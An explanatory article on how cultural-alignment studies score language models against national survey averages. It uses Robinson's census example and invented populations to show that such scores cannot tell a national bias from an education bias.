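# The ecological fallacy in country-level cultural alignment scores for language models

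## National averages, language models and the ecological fallacy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer survey questions, and researchers have used their answers to study which human populations they resemble. The researchers ask a model the questions from an international values survey, compare its answers with the pooled answers of each country's respondents, and give each country a country-level alignment score, which measures how close the two are. The closest countries tend to be rich and Western, and the usual conclusion is that the model's values are Western.

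Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) give a clear example of the inference in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five OpenAI models ten survey questions, told each model to answer as an average human being, and placed the answers on a map of cultural values that covers 107 countries and territories. The answers were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from African-Islamic ones. Tao and colleagues took this closeness as evidence of cultural bias and suggested that the English prompts, a skewed training corpus and the cultural values of a development team in the United States might have caused it.

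The objection is that a model's closeness to a country's average does not show which of the country's people it resembles, or which of their traits it matches. A model that answered like university graduates in every country would also be closest to the averages of rich Western countries, because graduates make up a larger share of the population in those countries.

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring how individuals differ from how the averages of their groups differ. Two rival hypotheses could explain the same alignment scores. The national hypothesis is that the model matches the people of certain countries, whatever their education. The shared-graduate hypothesis is that graduates hold similar views in every country, and the model matches those graduates.

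Recent papers still make the inference. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that a model told to answer as a "typical person" falls among the Catholic European countries, and interpreted this as a strong bias toward Western values. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) describes the default profile of current models as Western and secular-rationalist. The first evidence it cites is Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 finding that model opinions on American policy questions are closest to those of younger, college-educated, liberal Americans. But that finding compares groups of Americans with one another, so it fits a bias toward the educated at least as well as a bias toward the West.

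Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) write in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* that, apart from work by Santurkar and colleagues, studies of this kind have largely compared countries. They warn that merging a diverse population's opinions into one national figure can hide the role of other social divisions.

### The surveys and what a country mean contains

Most of these scores rest on the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in many countries. It began in 1981, has covered over 120 countries and started its eighth wave in January 2024, according to the Institute for Social Research's *World Values Survey (WVS)* page. The language-model studies mostly use the seventh wave (2017 to 2022). A joint file combines that wave with a sister survey, the European Values Study, and covers more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values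 Study's *new dataset versions* notice. Each national sample is modest. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* records a target of 1,200 adults, whom Gallup Korea spread over eight regions.

The European Social Survey (ESS) covers fewer countries but has detailed data on each respondent's education, income and occupation. Every two years it draws a new random sample of residents aged 15 and over. According to the survey's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each country must reach an effective sample of 1,500 people, or 800 if its population is below two million. The effective sample is the number of respondents, reduced to account for sampling methods that yield less information per person than simple random sampling. The eleventh round, in 2023 and 2024, surveyed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Wightman and colleagues chose the ESS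 partly because the WVS is old and widely discussed, so current models have very likely memorised its questions and results.

A respondent in either survey picks an answer from a fixed scale. One WVS question asks whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad, or something the respondent does not mind. The ESS asks, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. It also asks whether the government should reduce differences in income, with five options from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) adapts both of these ESS questions for language models. Traditionally, an interviewer has read such questions aloud in the respondent's home. In the ESS's twelfth round, half the sample completes the questionnaire alone, online or on paper, according to UKRI's *European Social Survey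 Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026).

The country mean is the average answer of all of a country's respondents to one question. Analysts usually weight it. If young men answered the survey less often than their share of the population would predict, each young man who did answer counts for somewhat more than one person. In symbols, with a for a respondent's answer and w for the respondent's weight:

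country mean = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

These weights make each national sample more representative of that country's own population, but they do not make two populations alike. If one country has four times as many graduates per head as another, properly weighted means will fully reflect that difference, as they should if the aim is to describe the two countries. Averaging also discards information about who gave which answer. A mean of 5 on the trust question can come from a country where everybody answers 5, or from one where half the people answer 2 and the other half answer 8. A model that answers 5 matches both means exactly but does not match any person's answer in the second country.

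Papers often summarize the pattern in the scores with the acronym WEIRD, which stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. The acronym describes societies, and a society can have some of these traits without the others. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) scored countries on all five components and found that Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong rank high overall although none of them counts as Western. Because WEIRD societies have many educated people, a model that resembles them could resemble Westerners, educated people anywhere, or some mixture of the two, and the label does not distinguish between these possibilities.

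### Robinson's census tables

The standard demonstration of the fallacy is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which concerns illiteracy in the United States. Robinson criticized a common practice in sociology. Researchers who wanted to know who voted for whom, or which young people became delinquent, often had figures only for districts, so they correlated the districts' percentages and drew conclusions about individuals. Robinson argued that this practice confuses two kinds of correlation. An individual correlation measures whether people who have one property also tend to have another. An ecological correlation measures how the percentage of people with one property relates to the percentage with the other across groups. ("Ecological" here refers to populations of places, not to nature.) Both range from −1 to +1.

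Robinson computed both from the 1930 census, for people aged ten and over.

| Property correlated with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | +0.203 | +0.773 | +0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | +0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation between race and illiteracy has the same sign among states as among individuals, but it is nearly four times as large. About 16 percent of Black Americans and just under 3 percent of white Americans were illiterate, yet the correlation among individuals is moderate because most people in both groups could read. The correlation between birthplace and illiteracy changes sign. In Robinson's counts, 9.9 percent of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1 percent of the native-born. But states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, so anyone who had only the state figures would have concluded that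 immigrants were more likely to be able to read than natives.

The reversal occurred because immigrants had settled mostly in states where the native-born were more literate than elsewhere. These states had low illiteracy rates because of their native-born residents, even though the immigrants raised the rates a little. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian showed in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data for this calculation and that the correct figure is −0.46, which still has the opposite sign to the individual-level correlation.

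Robinson traced the problem to group percentages, which don't show how many people belong to two categories at once. Among the 6.7 million people aged ten and over in the New England division, 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. From those totals alone, the number who were both could have been anything from zero to 76,000. The full table shows that it was 4,000. An ecological correlation uses only the totals, while an individual correlation depends on the overlap, so the two need not match.

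Robinson also stated the exact relation. Write T for the correlation among all individuals, W for the average correlation among individuals inside each area, and E for the ecological correlation. Let a and b, each between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the two properties cluster by area. Then:

E = (T − W × √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)) / (a × b)

Dividing by a × b enlarges the result when clustering is weak, which helps to explain why published ecological correlations look so strong. Robinson did not point out that the formula also implies something about W. If T is positive, E can be negative only if W is larger than T, so foreign birth went with illiteracy more strongly inside the average state than in the country as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with Robinson's remark that correlations inside homogeneous groups are certainly no larger than in the population at large, but it agrees with the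 history. Many immigrants lived in places where people were well schooled, so the comparison across the whole country made immigrants look more literate, relative to the native-born, than comparisons within states did.

Robinson did not use the phrase "ecological fallacy". Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea back to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike and finds the term first in a 1958 paper by the sociologist Hanan Selvin. Selvin discussed Émile Durkheim's book on suicide, which compared the suicide rates of Protestant and Catholic regions. A higher rate in Protestant regions does not establish that the people who killed themselves there were Protestants.

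### From states to countries

The same thing happens when the groups are nations. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, reanalysed a psychological study which had found that people in poorer nations report more meaning in life. The correlation with wealth across nations was indeed negative, but when they added each respondent's own income to the model, alongside national wealth and several other controls, richer individuals reported slightly more meaning. The proposed theories were about individual psychology, so the individual-level result was the one that tested them.

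Kuppens and Pollet also point out that neighbouring countries share much of their history and so cannot count as independent observations. When they rechecked a second study and allowed for region, the apparent effect of a country's age on its environmental record fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The same problem affects any list of the countries nearest to a model. If the nearest five are all Nordic, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

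Robinson's case carries over to language models roughly as follows.

| | The 1930 census | Country-level alignment scores |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | States | Countries |
| Trait of a person | Birthplace | Nationality |
| Outcome | Literacy | Closeness to the model's answers |
| Pattern among groups | States with more immigrants are more literate | Rich Western countries are closer |
| Tempting conclusion | Immigrants read better than natives | The model matches Westerners as Westerners |

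The parallel is loose in places. An immigrant in 1930 lived in a state and counted toward its illiteracy rate, whereas a language model belongs to no country and adds nothing to any country's mean. One research team did treat ChatGPT as an additional country and compared it with the national averages of 94,278 people in 65 nations, as IT Brief New Zealand reported, but this was a way to plot its answers, and the extra point represents no population. Researchers use the model more as a reference for comparing human respondents, then infer which human trait accounts for a respondent's closeness to it. Someone strict about terms might prefer to call the mistake confounding, but either way the country means do not contain the information that the conclusion needs.

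Nationality also differs from birthplace, which varied within every state. Robinson could therefore compare immigrants and natives in the same state. The usual analysis counts everyone in the Swedish sample as Swedish, so no comparison inside Sweden can isolate the effect of being Swedish. Education, income, age and religion do vary inside Sweden. A test therefore has to use one of these traits, for example by checking whether Swedish graduates are closer to the model than other Swedes, and whether Egyptian graduates are as close as Swedish ones.

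The national hypothesis may be true even though it does not follow from national averages. Closeness to a model might resemble Robinson's example of birthplace and illiteracy, with the pattern among countries misleading about the people in them. It might equally resemble his example of race and illiteracy, where the difference between individuals was real but the group figures exaggerated it. In the 1930 data, illiteracy also differed between states by more than their mix of racial and immigrant groups can explain, so place mattered in its own right. Countries may well matter to a model's scores in the same way.

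The shared-graduate hypothesis has to meet the same standard. Suppose alignment scores have a strong positive correlation with the share of graduates in each country. Concluding from this that language models align more closely with graduates would repeat the error Robinson originally described, with graduates in place of immigrants. The non-graduates in countries with many graduates might be the people who raise those countries' scores.

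Only individual answers can settle the question, and researchers now have access to them, unlike the sociologists Robinson criticised, who used district figures because they had nothing else. ESS data are free for non-commercial use, and each respondent's answers and schooling are in the same file. A study that compares a model with country means has usually computed those means from individual records like these.

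## How studies turn survey answers into a country score

To compute a country score, researchers need a record of the model's answers, a summary of the answers from the country's survey respondents, and a rule for comparing the two. The summary leaves out the respondents' schooling, income and age, and no later step can recover this information. Three papers from 2023 introduced procedures that later studies have copied or adapted. These procedures discard the variation among a country's respondents at different steps.

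### Comparing shares of answers

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues put 2,556 multiple-choice questions to a model from Anthropic. Their question set, GlobalOpinionQA, combines 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the seventh wave of the WVS.

For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer option. For each country, they counted the respondents who chose an option and divided by the number who answered the question:

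country's share for an option = respondents who chose the option / respondents who answered the question

They then compared the model's probabilities (P) with the country's shares (Q) and averaged the result over all n questions:

country's score = (1/n) × Σ [1 − JSD(P, Q)]

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Its calculation starts from the midpoint of the two distributions, M = (P + Q) / 2, and sums over the answer options:

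JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common.

One of the questions asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. Among the respondents, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it. If everybody else chose democracy, the formula gives a similarity of about 0.55 for the United States, 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia.

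When the researchers convert individual answers into country shares, they keep the number of respondents who gave each answer but lose who those respondents were. Up to 17 percent of the Russians preferred democracy, as the model did, and 41 percent of the Americans did not. The shares don't show whether the Russians who agreed with the model were mostly graduates. As written, the formula also counts every respondent equally, without the survey weights that analysts normally apply.

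Scoring the questions one at a time also discards information about which opinions go together. Suppose half the people in one country support both abortion and gun control and the other half oppose both. In another country, half support only abortion and the other half support only gun control. Each country is split evenly on each question, so any given model gets the same score for both, even though no one in one country shares both opinions with anyone in the other. Robinson's New England totals likewise did not show how many people were both Black and illiterate.

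The model's answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When Durmus and colleagues translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers did not become most similar to those of countries where people speak these languages. In a footnote, they acknowledged that averaging hides "significant variability in opinions within a country", but they considered some such simplifying assumption unavoidable. The formula does not require treating a country as one group, and would work just as well on the shares of Russian graduates who chose each answer.

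### Distance on a map of values

Tao and colleagues measured similarity as a distance on the Inglehart-Welzel Cultural Map. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of minorities and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position depends on ten survey items. Eight are about happiness, trust, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, and the other two are short indices of post-materialism and personal autonomy.

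The researchers started with the individual answers of 393,536 people in 112 countries and territories, from surveys between 2005 and 2022. They standardised the answers and applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of answers that vary most from person to person. They kept two of these sums and rescaled them to fit the published map:

x = 1.81 × (first component) + 0.38

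y = 1.61 × (second component) − 0.01

They averaged the coordinates of all respondents in each country and survey year, and then averaged the years. Five countries dropped out because at least one of the ten items had no valid answers there. The model's answers went through the same standardisation and the same weights, and the researchers averaged its coordinates over ten wordings of the prompt. The score is the straight-line distance between the two points:

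d = √( (x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)² )

GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. The nearest country to the older GPT-4 was Australia, at 0.86, about four times the distance between GPT-4o and Finland. Some country is always the closest, so readers also need the distance to judge whether a model is close to any country.

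Differences within a country remained in the data until almost the last step, when Tao and colleagues averaged the respondents' coordinates. Before that, each respondent with usable answers had a position on the map, and the researchers could have measured GPT-4o's distance from each one. The averaging replaced thousands of Finns with one point. Because it also combined survey years, that point can mix answers given more than a decade apart.

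The map's two components account for only 39 percent of the variation in the ten items, so a model can fall almost exactly on Finland's point and still answer some of the questions quite differently from most Finns.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models and 88 countries, but averaged each country's answers before, rather than after, running the component analysis. Disagreement within countries therefore doesn't affect even the axes. Principal component analysis uses correlations between questions, and here these are ecological correlations, with the distortions that Robinson described. Country averages also vary less than individual people's answers, so the same gap in raw answers amounts to more standard deviations, and distances on this map are not strictly comparable with those on Tao and colleagues' map.

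The broad pattern held after the change. Ten of the twelve models gave enough answers to receive a position, and all ten were in the self-expression half, including four from Chinese developers. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. The exact positions are less reliable, because changing the prompt's tone moved one model by 2.4 units.

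### Correlating across countries

A third procedure tests whether countries that are culturally more distant from the United States are less similar to a model. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues put the WVS questions to OpenAI's GPT and sampled 1,000 responses to each, about the size of a national sample. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables for 65 nations.

They averaged each nation's answers to each question and correlated these averages with GPT's answers. This gave each nation one number, which is high if GPT's answers are high and low on the same questions as the nation's averages. They then correlated these numbers with a published measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations, and found r = −.70. The average answers of nations culturally further from the United States tended to resemble GPT's less.

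The researchers first average the answers within each nation, then compute the main correlation from 49 data points. It is an ecological correlation, like the one Robinson computed for 48 states. Squaring it gives 0.49, so cultural distance from the United States accounts for about half of the variation among nations in their similarity to GPT. Because the calculation includes no variation among individual people, it cannot show whether an American is closer to GPT than an Ethiopian with the same schooling. Correlation is also unaffected by constant gaps, so if a model's answers were all exactly one point higher than a nation's averages, the two would still correlate perfectly.

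Atari and colleagues found that the relationship held when they allowed for neighbouring nations not being independent of one another, which partly meets the objection that Kuppens and Pollet raised against other cross-national studies. Similarity to GPT also correlated with three measures of development: .85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, .85 with the logarithm of income per head and .69 with the share of people who use the internet. Atari and colleagues had predicted positive correlations if GPT resembles people in WEIRD societies, and took the results as support. But schooling is one component of the Human Development Index, so the shared-graduate hypothesis also predicts a positive correlation with that index.

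A separate analysis grouped GPT with the United States and Uruguay, but GPT was an outlier compared with every human population on two of the main dimensions of variation in the data. Atari and colleagues concluded that GPT differs from humans in general but is closest to WEIRD cultures.

The study also used a task that does not ask for opinions. Participants see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that belong together. People in WEIRD societies more often pair things by category (hair and beard), and people elsewhere more often by function (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of participants from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human participants did the task on yourmorals.org, a research website, so these national averages describe the site's users in each country, who may be quite unlike the general population.

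### Scores for newer models

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with 66 countries and regions on 144 questions from the seventh wave of the WVS. They asked each model to state the percentage for every answer option, because earlier research had found that this works better than reading the probabilities directly from the model. Like Durmus and colleagues, they represented each country by the share of its respondents who chose each option, so differences between social groups disappear at the same step.

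The comparison rule is different. The Jensen-Shannon distance treats the options as unordered categories. If everyone in a country answers "agree", a model that always answers "agree strongly" gets the same score of zero as one that always answers "disagree strongly". Liu and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance (WD), which takes account of the order. It measures how much of one distribution has to move, and over how many steps of the scale, to turn it into the other. With k answer options, the score is:

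country's score = average over questions of [1 − WD / (k − 1)]

On a scale of "agree strongly", "agree", "disagree" and "disagree strongly", the model that always agrees strongly now scores 0.67 with that country, and the one that always disagrees strongly scores 0.33.

DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and farthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). On a question with five options, the American score corresponds to moving the answers by an average of 0.4 of a step, and the Egyptian score to almost 0.9 of a step. Slovakia and Mongolia were also among the six closest countries, and China was among the six farthest. GPT-5 had the highest average score across all countries (0.862). Prompt language mattered more than it had for Durmus and colleagues. Asking the questions in Chinese raised DeepSeek-R1's score for China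 from 0.817 to 0.850.

Liu and colleagues added a useful control by pooling human opinion across countries and measuring how similar each country is to this worldwide distribution. Countries with fairly typical opinions will score well with almost any moderate set of answers. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, for example, are close to DeepSeek-R1 but even closer to the human average. The United States is about equally close to both, so its first place is not remarkable in itself. The bias appears in the other countries, where DeepSeek-R1 is closer than the human average to some developed countries and farther from most of the rest, especially developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. This comparison is better evidence of bias than a raw ranking, though both sides of it still treat each national population as a whole.

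*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models in eleven languages on 63 items from the WVS and another values survey. The models leaned toward the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, regardless of where their developers were based. The word "Western" does not fit these results well, because they include Japan and because Chile and Mongolia scored high with DeepSeek-R1.

The most recent large comparison is by The Economist, which tested 25 models on the WVS questionnaire in June 2026 and placed them on the cultural map. According to *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, a report on the test in the Italian newspaper Il Post, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash landed beyond Sweden, the country at the self-expression extreme. Every model except Talkie was in the self-expression half. Talkie, which its developers trained only on texts from before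 1931, was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. The pattern that researchers found in 2023 is therefore still present in much newer models from several countries, which makes it robust as a finding about national averages.

### Distance to the average and average distance

A model's distance from a country's average differs from its average distance from the country's people. For a single question, the relation between them is exact. Let m be the model's answer, aᵢ the answer of respondent i, and ā the country mean. The gap between the model and a respondent has two parts:

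m − aᵢ = (m − ā) + (ā − aᵢ)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(m − ā)(ā − aᵢ). Over all respondents the cross terms add up to zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. What remains is:

average of (m − aᵢ)² = (m − ā)² + variance of the respondents' answers

A score based on country means contains only the first term on the right.

Suppose half the people in a country answer 2 on a ten-point scale and half answer 10. The mean is 6. A model that answers 6 matches the mean, but its answer is four points away from every person's. The mean squared distance from the model's answer to the people's answers is the squared distance to the mean plus the variance, which is 0 + 16 = 16.

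Everyone in a second country answers 8. The model is two points from both the country's mean and each person's answer, so the mean squared distance is 4. The divided country is closer to the model when a study compares means, but the united country is closer when it compares the model with individuals. A country's variance is the same for every model tested, so the choice of method does not affect how models rank for that country. It can affect how countries rank for a given model, which is the ranking that studies of national bias report.

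Language models often give neutral answers. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found fairly neutral responses on most topics, with progressive positions on a few, such as social tolerance. A neutral answer is close to the mean answer in a country that is evenly split between the extremes, even if hardly anyone there is neutral.

The same relation holds on the cultural map, where the variances along the two axes add up. The second term is easy to underestimate. Standardised component scores have a standard deviation of one, and the map multiplies them by 1.81 and 1.61. If Tao and colleagues rescaled standardised scores, the typical respondent was about 2.4 units from the worldwide average (the square root of 1.81² + 1.61²). Some of this scatter is between countries and some is within them, but the country points keep only the part between countries. GPT-4o is 0.20 units from Finland's point, but its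 typical distance from individual Finns would be that small only if Finns were nearly unanimous.

Scores based on the share of respondents who gave each answer avoid part of the problem, because they reflect disagreement. The table shows four measures for the divided country and three imaginary models. For the model that varies its answers, the mean squared distance compares each answer with that of a randomly chosen respondent.

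| Model's answers | Distance between means | Mean squared distance to people | Jensen-Shannon score | Wasserstein score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Always 2 | 4 | 32 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 half the time, 10 half the time | 0 | 32 | 1 | 1 |

The Jensen-Shannon score heavily penalises the model that answers 6, as it should if the aim is to find answers that people give. For a model that always gives the same answer, the Wasserstein distance is the average number of points between that answer and the respondents' answers, so "always 6" and "always 2" tie. The mean squared distance is lower for "always 6", although "always 2" agrees with half the population. Measuring the average distance to people's answers, instead of the distance to their average answer, therefore does not fully solve the problem, because it can still favour an answer that nobody gave.

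None of the measures depends on who gave which answer. The table would be the same whether all the graduates in this country answered 10 and everyone else answered 2, or the reverse.

### What the studies conclude

The procedures above can establish that a model is closest to country X, which is a claim about summaries for a particular set of questions, countries and prompts. Saying that the model "reflects the values of X's people" implies that it resembles people from X more than it resembles comparable people elsewhere, which these procedures do not test. Most of the papers contain both kinds of claim, often close together.

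Durmus and colleagues mostly keep to a narrow claim. They report that the model's answers are most similar to the "opinion distributions" of certain countries, which is what they measured. In the next sentence they go further and raise the potential for biases that "systematically favor" WEIRD populations. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what to do "when people within a country have dissenting opinions".

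Tao and colleagues write in their abstract that the models' values resemble those of "English-speaking and Protestant European countries". The distances they calculated support this if "countries" means the average positions of countries. In their discussion, they describe a bias that "favors the values of" those countries. This second wording treats a country as having one set of values, although their data contained hundreds of thousands of individual positions.

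Atari and colleagues go furthest in turning a comparison of countries into a claim about people. They describe their main analysis as a test of whether GPT's responses "mimic WEIRD people's psychology", and they attribute the result to "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", meaning that people in WEIRD societies wrote most of the training text. This explanation is plausible, but people who write a lot on the internet are unlikely to be a random sample of their societies, so training on their text could also produce a model that resembles a particular class of Westerners, or of people in general.

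Liu and colleagues suggest that the abundance of English and Spanish text has aligned DeepSeek-R1 with the "dominant views" of American, Canadian and Chilean society. But their score compares the whole distribution of answers, so it does not isolate dominant views. A model scores high by assigning the right share to minority opinions as well as to the majority's.

Later papers can also word a finding more strongly than the studies they cite. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) states that models are more likely to "express the values of people from Western countries" than those of any other population. It cites studies in which GPT models answered questionnaires more like participants from Western countries than like participants from elsewhere. Those studies compared answers, and the paper presents the similarity as evidence of whose values the models express.

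*LLMs and Cultural Values* is more careful. It refers to "the values associated with" a restricted set of countries, notes that members of a society do not always share its values, and calls its own equation of culture with country "a gross simplification". It argues that the simplification can still reveal broad effects, such as whether changing the prompt language moves a model's answers toward a country's average. This is reasonable as long as the claims are about averages.

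## How an education bias can look like a national one

If the shared-graduate hypothesis is true, a model that matches graduates everywhere will still be closer to some countries' means than to others, and a short calculation shows which.

Let p be the share of graduates in a country, G their mean answer to a question, and R the mean answer of everyone else. The country mean combines the two groups in proportion to their size:

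country mean = pG + (1 − p)R

The model answers G, so its distance to the country mean is:

|G − pG − (1 − p)R| = (1 − p) × |G − R|

The term 1 − p is the share of people without a degree, and |G − R| is the education gap, the difference between the average answers of graduates and non-graduates. A country is therefore close to the model if it has many graduates or if its non-graduates answer much as graduates do. In a country where everybody agrees with the graduates, the distance is zero even if hardly anyone has a degree.

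The formula is for a single question, but it carries over to the usual ways of computing a country score. On the map that Tao and colleagues used, a national sample's position is the average of its respondents' positions, so it lies on the straight line between the graduates' average position and the non-graduates'. The distance from the country to a model at the graduates' position is 1 − p times the length of that line. The Wasserstein distance, which Liu and colleagues used, shrinks by the same factor for a model that reproduces the graduates' whole distribution of answers. The Jensen-Shannon distance and Atari and colleagues' correlations do not follow the formula exactly, but by these measures too, a country gets closer to such a model as its share of graduates grows, provided the two groups' answers stay the same.

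### Three populations with the same country scores

In this invented example, a model answers 8 on a survey question with a scale from 1 to 10, and three countries have the following figures.

| Country | Share of graduates | Country mean | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 30% | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| C | 10% | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The model is closest to A and farthest from C. This would be the familiar result if A were a rich Western country and C a poor one elsewhere. At least three quite different populations have exactly these means, so the result would not show that the model has A's values, though many readers would conclude that it does.

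| Population | Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-graduate | Graduates | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| | Non-graduates | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| National | Graduates | 7.4 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| | Non-graduates | 7.4 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Additive | Graduates | 8 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| | Non-graduates | 7 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

For country C, the shared-graduate population gives 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, and the additive population gives 0.1 × 4.4 + 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.5. The other means work out in the same way.

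In the shared-graduate population, the model matches graduates from every country, and a graduate from C is as close to it as a graduate from A. In the national population, education makes no difference, so a graduate from C is as far from the model as C's other citizens and much farther than a typical person from A. The additive population follows a third, additive hypothesis, that country and education each shift a person's closeness to the model and that the education shift is about the same everywhere. In this population, graduates are one point closer to the model than non-graduates in every country, and people from A are 3.6 points closer than people from C with the same level of education.

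A study that uses only country means would report the same three distances for all of these populations. Better prompts, more questions of the same kind or a more precise estimate of each mean would not help, because the means are identical.

Under the shared-graduate hypothesis, countries can still differ widely in the views of people without degrees, who are the majority in all three countries. In the shared-graduate population, a typical non-graduate is five points from the model in C but only one point away in A. This difference affects the scores more than the number of graduates does. If C had as many graduates as A and its two groups kept their views, its distance would fall from 4.5 to 0.6 × 5 = 3.0. If it kept its 10 percent of graduates but its non-graduates came within one point of them, as in A, the distance would fall to 0.9. The objection that "rich countries just have more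 graduates" therefore relies on the smaller of the two effects, at least with these numbers.

### How little the means say about graduates

The three populations are only examples. The limits of the scale determine the full range of graduate averages that a country mean allows. In country C, non-graduates make up 90 percent of the population. If C's graduates all answered 1, the non-graduates would need to average 3.8 to produce a mean of 3.5. If the graduates all answered 10, the non-graduates would need to average 2.8. Both are possible, so C's mean is compatible with any average among its graduates. The same is true of B. In A, the graduates must average at least 3.5, because with a lower average the country mean would be below 7.4 even if everyone else answered 10.

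These limits are very wide for graduates. In a country with few graduates, the score mostly reflects non-graduates, and the country's mean limits their average to a range one point wide on the scale. A study that compares A with C is therefore comparing a population that is 40 percent graduates with one that is nearly all non-graduates, but it reports the difference as a national one.

The country means do not even show that graduates are closer to the model than non-graduates. Suppose A's graduates average 5 and its non-graduates average 9. The country mean is still 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4, but graduates are now three points from the model and non-graduates are one point away.

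Using the graduate shares as well does not solve this problem. In the example, the correlation between a country's share of graduates and its mean is 0.998 in all three populations, including the national one, where education has no effect on anybody's answer. Measuring education more accurately does not help either if a study measures it only for whole countries. For instance, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* based the "Educated" part of its WEIRD score on the average years of schooling of each country's adults aged 25 and over. An average that describes a whole society cannot show whether its better-schooled members are the ones who agree with a model.

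Statisticians have tried since the 1950s to estimate groups' answers from totals of this kind. Plescia and De Sio (2017), in *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, describe the oldest technique, which Leo Goodman proposed a few years after Robinson's paper. Goodman's method applies the formula for the country mean above to voting districts instead of countries, and assumes that G and R are unrelated to p across districts. A straight line fitted to the districts' figures then gives an estimate of R at p = 0 and of G at p = 1.

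For countries A, B and C, the best-fitting line is:

country mean = 2.17 + 12.86p

At p = 1 the line gives about 15, so the method estimates that graduates average about 15 on a scale that stops at 10. Plescia and De Sio explain that estimates are biased when the assumption fails and can fall outside the possible range, such as 105 percent of voters splitting their vote between parties. The assumption fails in all three invented populations. In the shared-graduate population, non-graduates average 7 where graduates are common and 3 where they are rare, and the method attributes this whole difference to the graduates.

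Plescia and De Sio had better grounds for the assumption. They studied voters who cast one vote for a party and another for a local candidate, in elections in New Zealand and Scotland where officials had published the true combinations of votes. They knew of no reason why a party's supporters should split their votes more often where the party is stronger, and each district was small and fairly uniform politically, unlike a country. Countries with many graduates also tend to be richer and have better schools for people who never go to university, so their non-graduates probably differ from non-graduates elsewhere. A researcher who gets an impossible estimate can at least tell that something is wrong, but with slightly different numbers, the same method could give a believable 8 for graduates in a population where education had no effect.

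### Predictions that differ

The hypotheses do make different predictions once researchers separate graduates from non-graduates before averaging. The table lists what each one implies in the example.

| Quantity, for A, B and C | Shared-graduate | National | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's distance to the country mean | 0.6, 2.1, 4.5 | 0.6, 2.1, 4.5 | 0.6, 2.1, 4.5 |
| Model's distance to graduates | 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 2.1, 4.5 | 0, 1.4, 3.6 |
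| Model's distance to non-graduates | 1, 3, 5 | 0.6, 2.1, 4.5 | 1, 2.4, 4.6 |
| Education gap | 1, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The distance to graduates is the most informative of these. For country C it is 0, 4.5 or 3.6, depending on which of the three hypotheses is true. The distance to C's non-graduates is much less useful, because it lies between 4.5 and 5 under all three. A study that compared only people without degrees would find large national differences whichever hypothesis was true.

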